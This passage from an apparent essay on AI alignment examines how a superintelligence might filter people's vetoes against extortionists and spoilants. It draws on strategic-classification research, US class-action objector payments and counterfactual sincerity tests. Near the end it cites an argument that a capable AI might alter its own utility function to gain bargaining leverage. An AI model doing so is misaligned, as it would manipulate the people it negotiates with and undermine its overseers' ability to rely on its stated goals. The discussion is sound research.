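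In other situations, secrecy can multiply the reviewers' mistakes by the number of different profiles that can look the same. Suppose three villagers object, one because of asthma, one because of a threatened well and one because of a baby who wakes easily. Each can send her own records or the same template letter. The filter initially rejects all three, although the woman with asthma deserves her veto. If the criteria are published, the villagers know they will fail and have no reason to switch to the template. When the reviewers discover their mistake, they have the woman's medical records and know what to accept next time. If the criteria are secret, the villagers have to guess and may all send the template. The reviewers then learn that they wrongly rejected somebody, but not what evidence to accept. If people with 20 different profiles could send the same letter, it could take around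 20 times as many mistakes to find out.

These are worst cases, in which an adversary chooses who comes next and the decision-maker uses no randomness. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would judge everybody correctly if people knew it, and that the decision-maker learns the truth after every verdict. Reviewers of vetoes may never learn who was sincere, so they would improve slowly even if they published their rule. The delay after a change is probably the more relevant danger for them, because any filter that tries to keep ahead of coaches must change often.

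### Publishing a clue that anyone can fake

Publishing a clue can help even when people can fake it very easily. Wang and colleagues show this with a firm that wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent. It can observe education, which makes workers more productive and takes talented people less effort. It has also noticed that a trivial feature, such as wearing glasses, is more common among talented applicants. Anybody could put on glasses, but applicants don't know that the firm is looking for them.

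The following numbers satisfy their conditions. The job pays 100, and half the applicants are talented. A talented worker is worth 160 to the firm and an untalented one nothing, and a course of study adds 30 to either. The course costs talented applicants 50 and untalented applicants 120. Seventy percent of talented applicants and 30% of untalented applicants wear glasses.

| | Criteria secret | Criteria published |
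|---|---|---|
| Who studies | Nobody | Talented applicants |
| Whom the firm hires | Everyone with glasses | Everyone who studied |
| Firm's profit per applicant | 6 | 45 |
| Talented applicant's average gain | 70 | 50 |

If the firm keeps its criteria secret, a talented applicant has a 70% chance of getting the job without studying, so she doesn't study. Once the firm publishes them, every applicant wears glasses, and glasses no longer help the firm identify talent. Talented applicants now have to study to stand out, while untalented applicants don't study because the course would cost them more than the job pays. The firm does much better, but the talented applicants do worse. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants prefer secrecy.

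Publishing the criteria doesn't always help the firm. If education is out of reach for everyone, or so easy to get that everyone gets it whatever the firm does, publishing only makes the clue useless.

Reviewers might detect malicious vetoes by noticing that extortionists tend to phone a valuer before they object. If reviewers published this clue, extortionists would phone after objecting instead. Publishing it would do little harm if sincere objectors could then distinguish themselves by doing something that extortionists find much harder, such as promising to stay in the house for ten years. But if the screening criteria include no such requirement, reviewers should keep the clue secret for as long as they can.

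### Revealing part of the rule, or adding chance

Telling people something true but incomplete can work better than telling them everything. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exam-like example. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 deserve to pass. Applicants gain 1 by passing and lose 1 for each point they raise their score. If the examiners announce the pass mark, the best they can do is set it at 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then raises their score to 2, so 45% of applicants pass without deserving to.

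Now suppose the mark is 2, but the examiners say only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. For undeserving applicants, going the extra 0.2 from 1.8 to 2 isn't worth it, because it raises their perceived chance of passing by only 0.1. They stop short of 2 and fail. Deserving applicants are at most 0.1 away from 2, so they go to 2 to be sure of passing. The examiners therefore judge every applicant correctly without lying.

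This works because everybody shares the same misleading belief and the examiners know it. An applicant whose coach had found out the real mark could pass from any score above 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove that choosing the best information to release is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, though manageable in simpler cases. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) go further and let the decision-maker choose the rule and its vague public description together.

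Another approach is to publish the odds of passing instead of a definite rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants deserve to pass, and the others can fake the required feature at a cost of half what passing is worth. Any fixed rule gives everyone the same verdict, so it is right half the time. A better rule accepts everyone who has the feature and gives everyone else a 50% chance. Faking then raises an undeserving applicant's chance of passing from 50% to 100%, a gain worth no more than the cost of faking, so nobody does it and accuracy rises to 75%.

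The same method would be nearly useless for the ransom strip. Faking is pointless only if it raises the chance of passing by no more than the cost of faking divided by the prize. For the strip's owner, that limit is £3,000 divided by £20,000, or 15 percentage points. If sincere vetoes passed 95% of the time, vetoes from people who openly wanted money would have to pass at least 80% of the time. If the filter blocked every veto from people who openly wanted money, it could pass at most 15% of sincere ones.

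The decision-maker also has to commit to the lottery, even though it will be tempted to drop it. Once nobody is faking the feature, the decision-maker could get better results by accepting only people who have it. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation arises whenever a random rule beats every fixed one, at least under their assumptions about costs. People who expect the decision-maker to give in will start faking again. Braverman and Garg's alternative is to blur the information that the decision-maker receives, which can also improve accuracy. This may be easier to enforce, because a decision-maker can't exploit details it never sees.

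The timing of the lottery matters too. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares drawing a rule at random after people respond with drawing it beforehand and showing it to them. If the draw comes afterwards, the decision-maker may keep making extra mistakes at a steady rate, compared with the best fixed rule, but if people see the result before they respond, the extra mistakes per person can shrink towards zero. The random draw helps against an adversary who chooses which people to send, and showing people the result helps them respond predictably. For a road, the filter's criteria could be drawn by lot and published on the day objections open. An extortionist could not buy land to suit them in advance, and a villager would still know what to show, although a coach could also read the criteria that day.

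### Why the results differ

In these models, secrecy works badly when sincere people must know the criteria to do what is needed to pass. It works well when they would pass anyway, or when the decision-maker can predict the wrong guesses that other people will make. Ghalme and colleagues show that a decision-maker who knows exactly how people will guess can choose a rule that allows for those guesses. They consider such knowledge unrealistic for a bank. A superintelligence that predicts people well might come much closer to it, so it would probably lose less by keeping its criteria secret.

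But even good predictions of people's mistakes don't help enough if extortionists guess better than sincere objectors, because the same secret rule has to apply to everyone. In the points example, suppose the superintelligence knows that villagers believe the requirement is 11.9. If it lowers the requirement to 11.9, the villagers pass, but so does a coached extortionist who starts at 9.9. If it keeps the requirement at 12, it rejects the extortionist but also wrongly rejects the villagers.

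None of this theory settles how people would respond to a real filter. Podimata notes that researchers have tried several models of partial information and that none has become standard. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) instead simulates ride-hailing with drivers run by language models, which can read a company's rule as text and act on it. The effect of disclosure depended on how the company assigned rides. Veto-holders could use chatbots to read a filter's criteria in the same way, so a published filter needs testing against such readers before anyone relies on it.

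### Who learns a secret filter first

Every ruling reveals something about the criteria. If the filter uses a secret cut-off between 0 and 100, a coach can find it to within a point with seven test vetoes, by halving the range each time. To learn which of the ten items in a successful file are necessary, the coach will usually need only ten more files, each with one item missing. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected people's data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. Colombia's scoring method stayed obscure for only a few years.

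A filter could leak less information by not telling people whether their vetoes counted. If several people veto the same road and it is cancelled, they can't tell whose veto counted. But if the road goes ahead, everyone who vetoed it knows that their veto didn't count. Silence would also leave sincere objectors unsure whether they had any protection.

A coach can use what he learns about the criteria with hundreds of clients, while a villager may cast only one veto in her life. In the loan simulations, secrecy did the most harm to people with few connections, who had little to learn from. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) analyses how gaps between groups depend on what people already believe and how unclear the released information is. Secrecy therefore gives a temporary advantage over extortionists who work alone, and after that it mostly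 helps those who can afford a coach.

A sincere objector who doesn't know the criteria may also withhold information that would have helped. The woman with the kitchen window might fear that any mention of money looks like extortion, and so never say that double glazing would solve her problem. Nobody offers it, and either the road stays blocked or her veto fails, both of which are worse than paying for the glazing.

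The people who run the filter may prefer secrecy for their own reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that secrecy can hide decision-makers' errors, biases and laziness, so we should expect them to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Their warnings may still be correct, but if they claim that publication would be disastrous, somebody independent should test the claim, for example by giving the criteria to a few hired coaches and seeing how many fake vetoes they can get past the filter.

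### Options between publishing and hiding

One compromise is to publish the purpose of the filter but hide the test. Reviewers could say that a veto protects people from serious harm to their own lives, and that they will ask about daily routines, without revealing the questions. This would tell sincere objectors what to talk about without showing extortionists how reviewers will check their answers. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a technology firm tells candidates which programming topics an interview will cover. The experiment on faked brain injuries offers some support, because knowing the symptoms helped volunteers only when they also knew how the test caught fakers. But the questions will leak, so reviewers will have to keep replacing them, and the new ones may be unfair in ways nobody has had time to notice.

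Reviewers could also use a broad standard, such as "a serious harm that the objector did not seek out". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. An extortionist can't prepare a claim to fit criteria that reviewers haven't settled yet. The drawback is that everyone has to work out what the standard means. If it costs £50,000 to decide in advance whether a spoiled view counts as harm, and £200 for each objector to get a lawyer's opinion, the rule becomes cheaper once more than 250 people need to know. Standards therefore suit unusual vetoes better than common ones. They also tend to produce inconsistent decisions, like the American rulings on jury strikes.

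Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its details are fixed, so a standard can be detailed too. Reviewers could apply very detailed criteria that they settle only after receiving the vetoes. Extortionists couldn't prepare for those details until the first rulings became precedents, which a coach could then read like any other rule.

Random audits hide which vetoes reviewers will check, while leaving the criteria public. This secrecy remains effective over time, because knowing who was audited last year doesn't help anyone predict a fair lottery this year. Sincere objectors also know what to show, because they can read the criteria. But audits can't expose an extortionist whose factual claims are all true.

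The last option keeps the rule secret but stops the operators from changing it to suit themselves. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes subtler ways than total transparency to hold computerised decisions to account. One tool is a sealed commitment. Before anyone casts a veto, the operators write down the rule, add a long random string, and run both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. They publish only the code. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the code, and the operators can't swap in another rule because its code would not match. When they later reveal the rule and the string, anyone can run the function and check that it produces the published code.

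The operators may not have to reveal the rule at all. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll's doctoral thesis, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, combines such proofs with commitments so that an operator can show it followed a policy while keeping all or part of the policy secret. For a veto, the operators would prove that the sealed rule gives this verdict when applied to this file. Kroll and colleagues also suggest that overseers concentrate on invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input. For instance, an overseer could get proof that the filter never considers an objector's wealth without learning what it does consider.

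Researchers have designed similar systems for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes one for court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and later prove that they behaved consistently. The system can also produce overall statistics without exposing individual cases. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can back-date and that allow public audits even when the rules are secret.

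Braverman and Garg's lottery depends on the operators' promise to keep using it after people stop faking. A commitment would also help with this promise. If the operators sealed the random numbers together with the rule, they could not drop the lottery unnoticed.

Sealing a rule doesn't make it a good one, though, and the proof would work equally well for a filter that rejected every veto from people who write badly. The proof also requires criteria exact enough for a computer to apply, so it can't cover a broad standard that reviewers interpret case by case. Verdicts still reveal as much about the criteria as before, and a villager who sees only a code still doesn't know what evidence to bring, such as a diary or noise meter readings.

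## Can a filter be designed so that adapting to it does no harm?

Adapting to a filter does no harm if passing it requires giving up whatever made the veto damaging. The criteria could then be public, and reviewers would not need to know why anyone met them.

The owner of the ransom strip could satisfy a filter that requires photographs of her garden and still ask for £20,000. She could also satisfy one that requires a binding promise never to take anything for withdrawing her veto, but the veto would then earn her nothing and she would have no reason to cast it. HLLI (2023), an American legal group, published a similar promise by a man objecting to a lawsuit settlement, who declared that he would not withdraw his objection or any appeal in exchange for payment. A coach could easily copy his wording for an extortionist, but the promise would be useless to her if a court held her to it.

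### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming a rule from improving in response to it. Its example is a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, where anyone can help write the code. Once applicants know this, they contribute more, and the company gets better programmers if contributing improves their skills. If contributing is only something that good programmers tend to do, the extra contributions lengthen applicants' records without making them better at programming.

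To measure the difference, Miller and colleagues compare Y, the quality the decision-maker cares about, before and after people respond to a rule f:

I(f) = average Y after people respond − average Y before

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming. For vetoes, let Y be 0 for an extortionist and 1 for anyone else. Suppose 50 of 1,000 veto-holders are extortionists, so the average is 0.95. A rule that requires garden photographs leaves the average at 0.95 even if all 50 comply, so I(f) is 0. If a ban on payment makes 40 of them give up extortion, the average rises to 0.99 and I(f) is 0.04. Those 40 people may be as greedy as before, but they no longer block roads for money.

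Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom of a good trait can still produce improvement, if the easiest way to change the symptom also changes its cause. Never having dropped a veto for money is one symptom of honesty. If an extortionist can easily send the payment through her cousin, she will respond to a filter that requires a clean record by hiding the money. If hiding it costs more than the payment is worth, her easiest way to keep a clean record is to stop taking payments.

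A designer therefore has to know what causes what, and how hard each response would be. Guessing is risky. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality isn't a good way to raise productivity, even though it sounds like one.

They also prove that designing a rule to improve a chosen quality requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could either find a rule that improves any quality you name or determine that none exists. You know that skill and open-source contributions are linked, but not which causes which, so you use the procedure to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. If it finds one, contributing causes skill, and if none exists, skill causes contributing. By repeating this for every linked pair of features, you could find the direction of every causal link, assuming that people can always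 improve an effect by changing its cause. Records of past behaviour generally can't reveal those directions, so the procedure can't work from records alone.

Experiments can help identify causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) mentions methods that learn about causes from how people respond to published rules, and others that assume part of the answer. American courts have unintentionally run a rough experiment of this kind on people who sell their objections.

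### Objectors who sold their appeals

In an American class action, lawyers sue on behalf of a large group, and a judge has to approve any settlement. The lawyers on both sides want the settlement, so usually only objecting members of the group point out its faults. If the judge overrules them, they can appeal.

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *The End of Objector Blackmail?*, explains how this right became a source of income. An appeal can take years, and the group's lawyers normally can't collect their fees until it ends, so they would rather pay the objector to drop it. Some lawyers reportedly go from settlement to settlement looking for group members to represent as objectors. "Blackmail" is a figure of speech here, but the objectors' power to delay works like a temporary veto, and they use it as the owner of the ransom strip does.

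In 2003 the federal rules began to require a judge's permission to withdraw an objection, but not an appeal, so extortionists waited and sold their appeals instead.

Some judges tried to make appeals expensive by ordering objectors to post a bond, in one case for $13.5 million. Fitzpatrick points out that few honest objectors have that much money, or enough at stake to risk it, while an extortionist who only wants to cause delay can appeal against the bond as well. Courts still demand large bonds, although whether objectors can pay is very weak evidence of whether they are sincere. After a train carrying hazardous materials derailed in Ohio in 2023, the railway agreed to a $600 million settlement, and five people appealed against it. According to *E. Palestine Train Derailment*, the appeals court dismissed their appeals because they had not paid an $850,000 bond.

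The lawyers themselves found a better remedy in "quick-pay" terms, which let them collect their fees as soon as the judge approves the settlement and require them to refund the money if an appeal overturns it. More than a third of federal class settlements in 2006 had such terms. Delay then hurts the lawyers less, but fighting an appeal still costs money, so paying to have it dropped may be worthwhile.

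Fitzpatrick proposed forbidding objectors to take payment for dropping their appeals. This would leave people who wanted only a payment with no reason to appeal, without stopping those who wanted a better settlement. Objectors could still make a deal if it changed the settlement for the whole group and a judge agreed.

The rule-makers adopted only a partial ban. Since December 2018, Federal Rule 23(e)(5) has prohibited payment for dropping or forgoing an objection or appeal unless a judge approves the payment after a hearing. NCLC's *FRCP 23 2018 Amendments Redline* (2019) reproduces the drafting committee's reasons. The committee accepted that paying an objector may help the group in a particular case, but thought that allowing such payments encourages more objections made for improper purposes. The rule also covers payments to third parties and lets objectors withdraw without permission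 if they get nothing in return.

### What followed the 2018 rule

Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Objector Blackmail Update*, found six requests for approval up to April 2020. Judges granted four of them.

| Case | Fees of the group's lawyers | Proposed payment | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | $8.5 million | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Experian | $10.5 million | $10,000 | Yes |
| Western Union | $425,000 | $79,740 | No |
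| Foreign exchange | $300.3 million | $300,000 | No |
| Dental supplies | $26.7 million | $150,000 | Yes |
| Takata airbags | $74.8 million | $1.9 million, to twelve objectors | Yes |

In two of the approved cases, one reason for approval was that the payment would avoid further delay. Fitzpatrick compares this to paying a bank robber to return the bank's money, since the objectors had caused the delay by appealing. In two cases, the reason was that the objection had helped frame the issues, which could be said of almost any objection. Fitzpatrick found only the justification for the Takata payment at all persuasive, because those objectors had suggested a lottery to increase participation in the settlement. In the dental case, $100,000 of the payment was a donation to a professional association, so a ban that covered only money paid to the objector would have missed most of it.

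Even so, extortion may have become less profitable. Where the amounts were public, the approved payments mostly reflected the hours the objectors' lawyers had worked rather than how much the other side stood to lose from delay.

Fitzpatrick also used software that reads court records to check whether appeals had fallen. Appeals in settled class actions rose from 107 in 2018 to 120 in 2019, while the number of settled cases fell from 2,809 to 2,691, so the rate rose from about 38 appeals per 1,000 cases to about 45. The count is crude because it includes appeals by anyone, and objectors had appealed against only 27 settlements in 2006. Total appeals could therefore rise even if extortion fell sharply.

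Other observers disagree about the rule's effect. In a survey by Western Alliance Bancorporation (2020), 60% of participants thought it had helped the settlement process, but several lawyers told the bank they saw little effect on professional objectors. Cabraser and Steinman (2020), in *What Is a Fair Price for Objector Blackmail?*, are more hopeful than Fitzpatrick and argue that the rule has already stopped some improper payments and brought others into the open. Legal Newsline's *Attempted payoff by class action lawyers to objector rejected by judge* describes a case that the rule's supporters would count as a success. Law firms, including Cabraser's own, had agreed to give a man $25,000 to drop his objection to a $114 million settlement. The judge rejected the payment because she didn't want to set a precedent.

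None of this is good evidence that the rule reduced extortion. It also isn't much evidence against removing the reward, because the rule still let judges approve payments, and in Fitzpatrick's small sample they usually did.

A federal appeals court came closer to removing it in 2020. Three people had objected to a $7.5 million settlement over dietary supplements, then appealed and dropped their appeals for $130,000 in total. A lower court let them keep the money because it found no proof of blackmail. Hamilton (2020), in *Theodore Frank v. Target Corporation*, held that they had to give it up for the benefit of the group. If their objections had merit, they had sold a chance of a better settlement that belonged to everyone, and if not, they had profited only by holding up everyone else's claim.

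This argument works whatever the objectors were thinking, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether somebody is lying. The jury rules that dropped the question of intent have the same advantage. In a later case over T-Mobile's customer data, by contrast, a judge struck out an objection for being made in bad faith. According to Justia's *Daruwalla v. Hampe* (2024), the lawyers' history as serial objectors influenced that finding. An honest client who hires such a lawyer could lose her objection because of what he did for other people.

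### A veto that can never earn anything

The equivalent rule for a superintelligence is that a veto-holder may stop an action but never gain a concession by doing so. The owner of the strip can keep the lorries off her land, but nobody may pay her to let them in. The ban has to cover payments to her cousin, donations to her favourite charity and payments for not casting a veto. The rule should still let her withdraw her veto without payment if she changes her mind.

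If the ban holds, it stops extortionists without anyone having to identify them, but it doesn't stop spoilants, who get what they want when the action fails. It doesn't directly silence sincere objectors, but it can hurt them in another way.

Suppose the road is worth £100,000 to the surrounding villages, and the woman with the kitchen window would lose £8,000 worth of enjoyment. If the villages could pay her £10,000, everyone would be better off. With payments banned, she can either block the road, which wastes a net benefit of £92,000, or put up with the lorries for nothing. A generous person might well put up with them, so the ban is hardest on generous people, who least deserve it.

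Fitzpatrick admits that bans of this kind usually prevent some useful deals, but argues that class actions are an exception. A good objection to a settlement would help many members of the group, so a private deal with one objector deprives the others of that help. This argument doesn't apply to the woman at the window, because the lost enjoyment is hers alone and paying her for it deprives nobody. Class actions are therefore a favourable case for the ban, which would block useful deals more often if it were applied to individual vetoes.

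One way to reduce those costs is to pay everybody on the lane a fixed sum for the noise, whether or not they object. As long as the sum never goes up after a veto, nobody can use a veto to extort more money. But Fitzpatrick notes that courts are not very good at setting prices for other people's losses. Even if a superintelligence did it better, a fixed sum would be too low for somebody unusually attached to her quiet kitchen, and a large town would nearly always have such a person.

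Another approach is to borrow Fitzpatrick's exception and allow changes that help everyone in the same position. For example, the woman could agree to the road on the condition that lorries stop running at night. An extortionist who has no trouble sleeping would gain little from this condition.

Extortionists might also adapt by becoming more serious. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news website, suggested that the 2018 rule could lead professional objectors to pursue their appeals more earnestly. If they earned their fees by improving settlements, this would be improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense. Judges can already reward such work, and one objector's lawyers received $180,000 after he defeated an earlier version of the supplements settlement. But if an appeal is weak, pursuing it earnestly only prolongs the delay. A filter for vetoes could safely repay the cost of gathering evidence,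 but rewarding every successful veto would bring the extortionists back.

### Limiting the veto to one's own life

Cederborg's rule about preferences suggests a different kind of filter. The AI counts a wish about Steve only if the wish shows concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it, so nobody has to assess how sincerely other people hold their wishes about him.

The rule would protect Dave, the knuckle-cracker in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. An AI that follows the group would change him against his will. Each neighbour's wish concerns Dave, expresses no care for his welfare and is one he wouldn't approve of, so under the rule the AI ignores all these wishes, however many there are, and leaves him alone.

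The rule also leaves the fanatics in the parliament of delegates with nothing to bargain with. Their wish to punish their victims doesn't count, because the victims don't approve of it and it shows no concern for them. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested a milder version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. In the parliament, the sadist could demand extra cake for giving up the spanking, but under the rule he can only ask for cake like everybody else.

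The equivalent for vetoes is to let each person block only what the superintelligence would do to her. A spoilant could refuse a cure for herself but couldn't keep it from anyone else. Gregg and Jeff could no longer block help for heretics. This filter stops many spoilants, including the honest fanatics who would pass any test of sincerity.

The filter doesn't stop extortionists, because the road really would cross the strip owner's land. A spoilant who owned the strip could also block the road, just to annoy the villages.

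The limited veto and Cederborg's rule about preferences protect people in different ways. Suppose Dave's neighbours sincerely want him to stop cracking his knuckles because they think it will ruin his joints. Their wish expresses concern for his well-being, so the rule lets it count even though Dave disagrees, but a veto would let him refuse. A veto that covers only what happens to the person holding it isn't enough, though. Cederborg points out that an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could destroy something he cares about, such as a forest, without doing anything to Steve himself. The rule makes it less likely that the AI will want to hurt him.

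### The shared climate

Some actions affect everyone at once. Suppose the superintelligence proposes to cool the climate by one degree. A farmer in a cold valley would lose his harvest, and a family on a low coast would keep its house. The temperature can't be set separately for each person, and the farmer can truthfully say that the cooling would be done to him. If he has a veto, the cooling doesn't happen.

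The coastal family may reply that leaving the climate alone harms them, so they should be able to veto that, which leaves no option. This illustrates Cederborg's more general claim that, in a large population, anything a powerful AI does will make things worse for someone, and so will doing nothing. Limiting what a veto can be about doesn't help here, because the climate affects everyone.

A designer could make the farmer accept losses up to some level, as Neeman proposed for pollution. Or people could vote on the temperature and keep their vetoes for things the superintelligence can do to one person at a time, such as moving the farmer to a warmer valley. But a vote would again let a majority that barely cares outvote people who could lose everything. I don't see a version of this filter that avoids both problems.

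### When somebody else's life becomes your injury

A published limit also gives people a reason to say they are harmed by how others live. Dave's neighbour can say that the cracking hurts her ears. Gregg can say that seeing happy heretics makes him ill, and this may be true.

One possible test is whether the action would still harm the person if she never found out about it. The lorries would wake the woman on the lane even if nobody had told her about the road. A happy heretic on the other side of the world affects Gregg only because Gregg knows or believes that he is happy. The superintelligence could offer to soundproof the wall of Dave's neighbour, and if she still wants Dave changed, the noise wasn't her main complaint.

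This would stop Gregg, but it would also take vetoes away from many decent people. A woman who doesn't want a car park built over her grandmother's grave suffers only because she knows about it. So does a father who objects to what the superintelligence plans to do to his adult son. Intef and Ahmose, with their ruined temples, would lose their vetoes too, which would end their deadlock by ignoring what matters most to them.

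The designers could make exceptions for graves and sacred places. Gregg would then say that the whole earth is sacred and that unpunished heretics defile it. He already believes something close to this, so he would need little coaching to say it.

### Refusing threats

A ban on payment stops honest deals along with extortion. A policy of refusing only threats would still allow honest deals, if the superintelligence could carry it out. The superintelligence would compensate people for what they lose from an action, but give nothing to anyone who uses a veto merely as a threat.

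Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people with different values could gain a great deal by trading with each other, but that threats could destroy much of this value. When a veto-holder threatens to block an action, the people who need it lose money if they give in, and the action doesn't happen if the veto-holder carries out the threat.

A threat and an honest refusal can sound the same. Both women on the lane might say, "Pay me or there will be no road." They differ only in whether they would still block the road if nobody could pay them. A test of sincerity depends on the same hidden fact, so the policy is no harder to game than such a test.

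The policy can also silence sincere objectors who bargain. Suppose the woman with the window asks for £24,000, three times her real loss, because she expects the villages to haggle. A superintelligence that took this for a threat and offered nothing would leave her with a real grievance and a veto. It would do better to offer her £8,000 and no more, but it would need to know what the quiet is worth to her. Someone who would drop her veto in return for an apology might also look like an extortionist, since she wants a concession and has said which one she would accept.

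Even if the superintelligence could recognise threats perfectly, it would have to keep refusing them when refusal was expensive. Suppose a cure is worth £1 billion and one extortionist demands £1 million to let it through. Paying him costs far less than losing the cure, but if one person in a million worldwide made the same demand, the total would be about £8 billion. On a small scale, the judges who approved payments to avoid delay made the mistake of considering only the appeal in front of them, and not the appeals that payment would encourage.

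Fitzpatrick suggests that the parties to a class settlement could bind themselves not to pay objectors by including a "poison pill", which would cancel the settlement if the group's lawyers or the defendant paid one. Extortionists would know in advance that nobody could pay them without losing the settlement. Fitzpatrick had never seen anyone try this, and a defendant who regretted the settlement could escape it by paying an objector on purpose. The pill also blocks all side payments, so it is closer to the ban than to a policy that picks out threats.

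Refusing to give in to threats does not stop a true spoilant, because she isn't making a threat. Cederborg describes the fanatics in the parliament as non-strategic. They want the heretics punished and would vote for it whether or not anyone offered them a deal. Refusing to bargain with them would at least stop them from collecting concessions, but under an individual veto they could still block the action.

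The policy might make some extortionists worse. If the superintelligence gives in only to people who would block the road even if they gained nothing by it, the owner of the strip has a reason to become such a person. She could teach herself to hate lorries, or have her mind altered if the technology exists. Her refusal would then be genuine and her veto harder to remove. To deal with her, the superintelligence would have to find out how she came to hate lorries, and refuse to pay if she acquired the hatred in order to be paid.

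A designer who can't tell threats from honest refusals could combine the ban on payment with the limit on subject. The owner of the strip could then earn nothing from her veto, and Gregg could not use his against heretics. But the villages would still lose their road if a spoilant owned the strip, and the woman with the kitchen window still couldn't accept the £10,000 that everyone wanted her to have.

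## Could a superintelligence read sincerity directly, and would that end the gaming?

A superintelligence that could read sincerity directly would stop people from passing the filter with rehearsed words, but they could still game it. An extortionist who can't fake a grievance may try to acquire a real one, or find someone who already has one.

The proposal is for the superintelligence to ignore stated reasons and apply a counterfactual test. It models each veto-holder well enough to predict what she would choose in situations that never arise, then counts her veto only if she would still veto the action when no concession could follow.

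An extortionist vetoes only to get paid. If payment were impossible, the owner of the ransom strip would let the road through, but the woman with the kitchen window would still block it. The model predicts this difference directly, whereas garden photographs and early objections are only clues to it. Coaching doesn't help an extortionist, because nobody asks the veto-holder a question whose answer she could rehearse.

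The result depends, though, on whether objecting takes effort in the imagined world. Suppose a villager values the afternoon it takes to object at £100 and the peace he would lose to the lorries at £60. He wouldn't object without hope of payment, so he fails, although his loss is real. If objecting takes no effort, he passes. But then the owner of the strip also passes if the lorries would bother her even slightly, and she can hold out for £20,000 over a loss of £5. The superintelligence would therefore have to predict how much each person minds, as well as whether they mind.

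A spoilant still passes a test of sincerity, because she wants the harm itself, "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic", in Arbital's words. Reading her mind more accurately would only make the superintelligence more certain that she is sincere.

### Changing the mind instead of the letter

Suppose the owner of the strip hears about the test two years before anyone proposes the road. She has no feelings about lorries, but she could talk herself into some. She could join a campaign against traffic and complain about diesel fumes every day until she believes she would refuse the road at any price.

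She could then pass a lie detector, but not necessarily the counterfactual test, since people can be wrong about themselves. Arbital gives the example of someone who is convinced he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban. A good model of the strip's owner might show that she would lose interest in lorries within a week if the money disappeared. But two years of complaining may have changed her. If she now lies awake whenever a lorry passes, she would block the road even with no money at stake, and the model would correctly predict this.

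A quicker method is to sign a contract that binds her to pay her brother £50,000 if the road opens without her having received a payment. In the imagined world where nobody can pay her, letting the road through would cost her £50,000, so she vetoes it and passes the test even though she doesn't mind lorries.

She could instead have her mind altered, if that becomes possible. A permanent hatred of lorries would be worthwhile only if the payment outweighed the misery, but she could have the change reversed the day after she collected the money. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay in which Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats, warns that groups could modify or bind themselves to threaten others, and that preventing this might be quite hard. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020)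 make the related argument that a highly capable AI might have reason to change its utility function, which ranks the outcomes it cares about, to improve its bargaining position.

Finally, the owner could recruit someone else instead of altering her own preferences. Suppose she sells the strip to a retired violinist who loves quiet, under a contract that gives her a third of anything he later receives for access. He values the quiet he would lose to the road at £15,000. Because he keeps only two thirds of any payment, he honestly refuses to accept less than £22,500, and if the villages pay that, she makes £7,500. He isn't pretending or threatening anybody, and he would block the road even if nobody could pay him. She could also raise a daughter to love the silence of the lane. That is too slow for one road, but perhaps not for a religious or political movement that expects a superintelligence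 to go on asking for consent for centuries.

### Manipulating values at the source

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems that follow a society's combined values. The designers have to decide whose values count (which Baum calls standing), how to measure them and how to combine them. Even after the designers have fixed all three rules, other people can change the values the system measures.

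People trying to game the process can change what others value through argument, propaganda or forced assimilation. They can also change who exists to be counted. Baum mentions governments that have encouraged births in one group or sterilised members of another. If AI systems had standing, someone could produce a majority by copying software onto new hardware.

Baum is writing about systems that combine many people's values, in which adding one person hardly changes the result. A person with a veto can block a decision alone, so a recruiter needs only one violinist.

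People who want an action to go ahead can use the same methods against a sincere objector. In one of Baum's examples, a country builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the first country's population so that the AI will follow the rival's values instead. Under an individual veto, killing a single objector could be enough. Persuading or frightening her would also work, and a test of her present state of mind would then correctly show that she no longer objects. A filter designed only to detect fake objections would miss this.

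In one response, the superintelligence could ask whether the strip owner's objection to the road would exist if nobody had ever hoped to profit from it, instead of predicting whether she would veto the road now. This exposes the contract with her brother, the temporary hatred of lorries and the two years of deliberate complaining.

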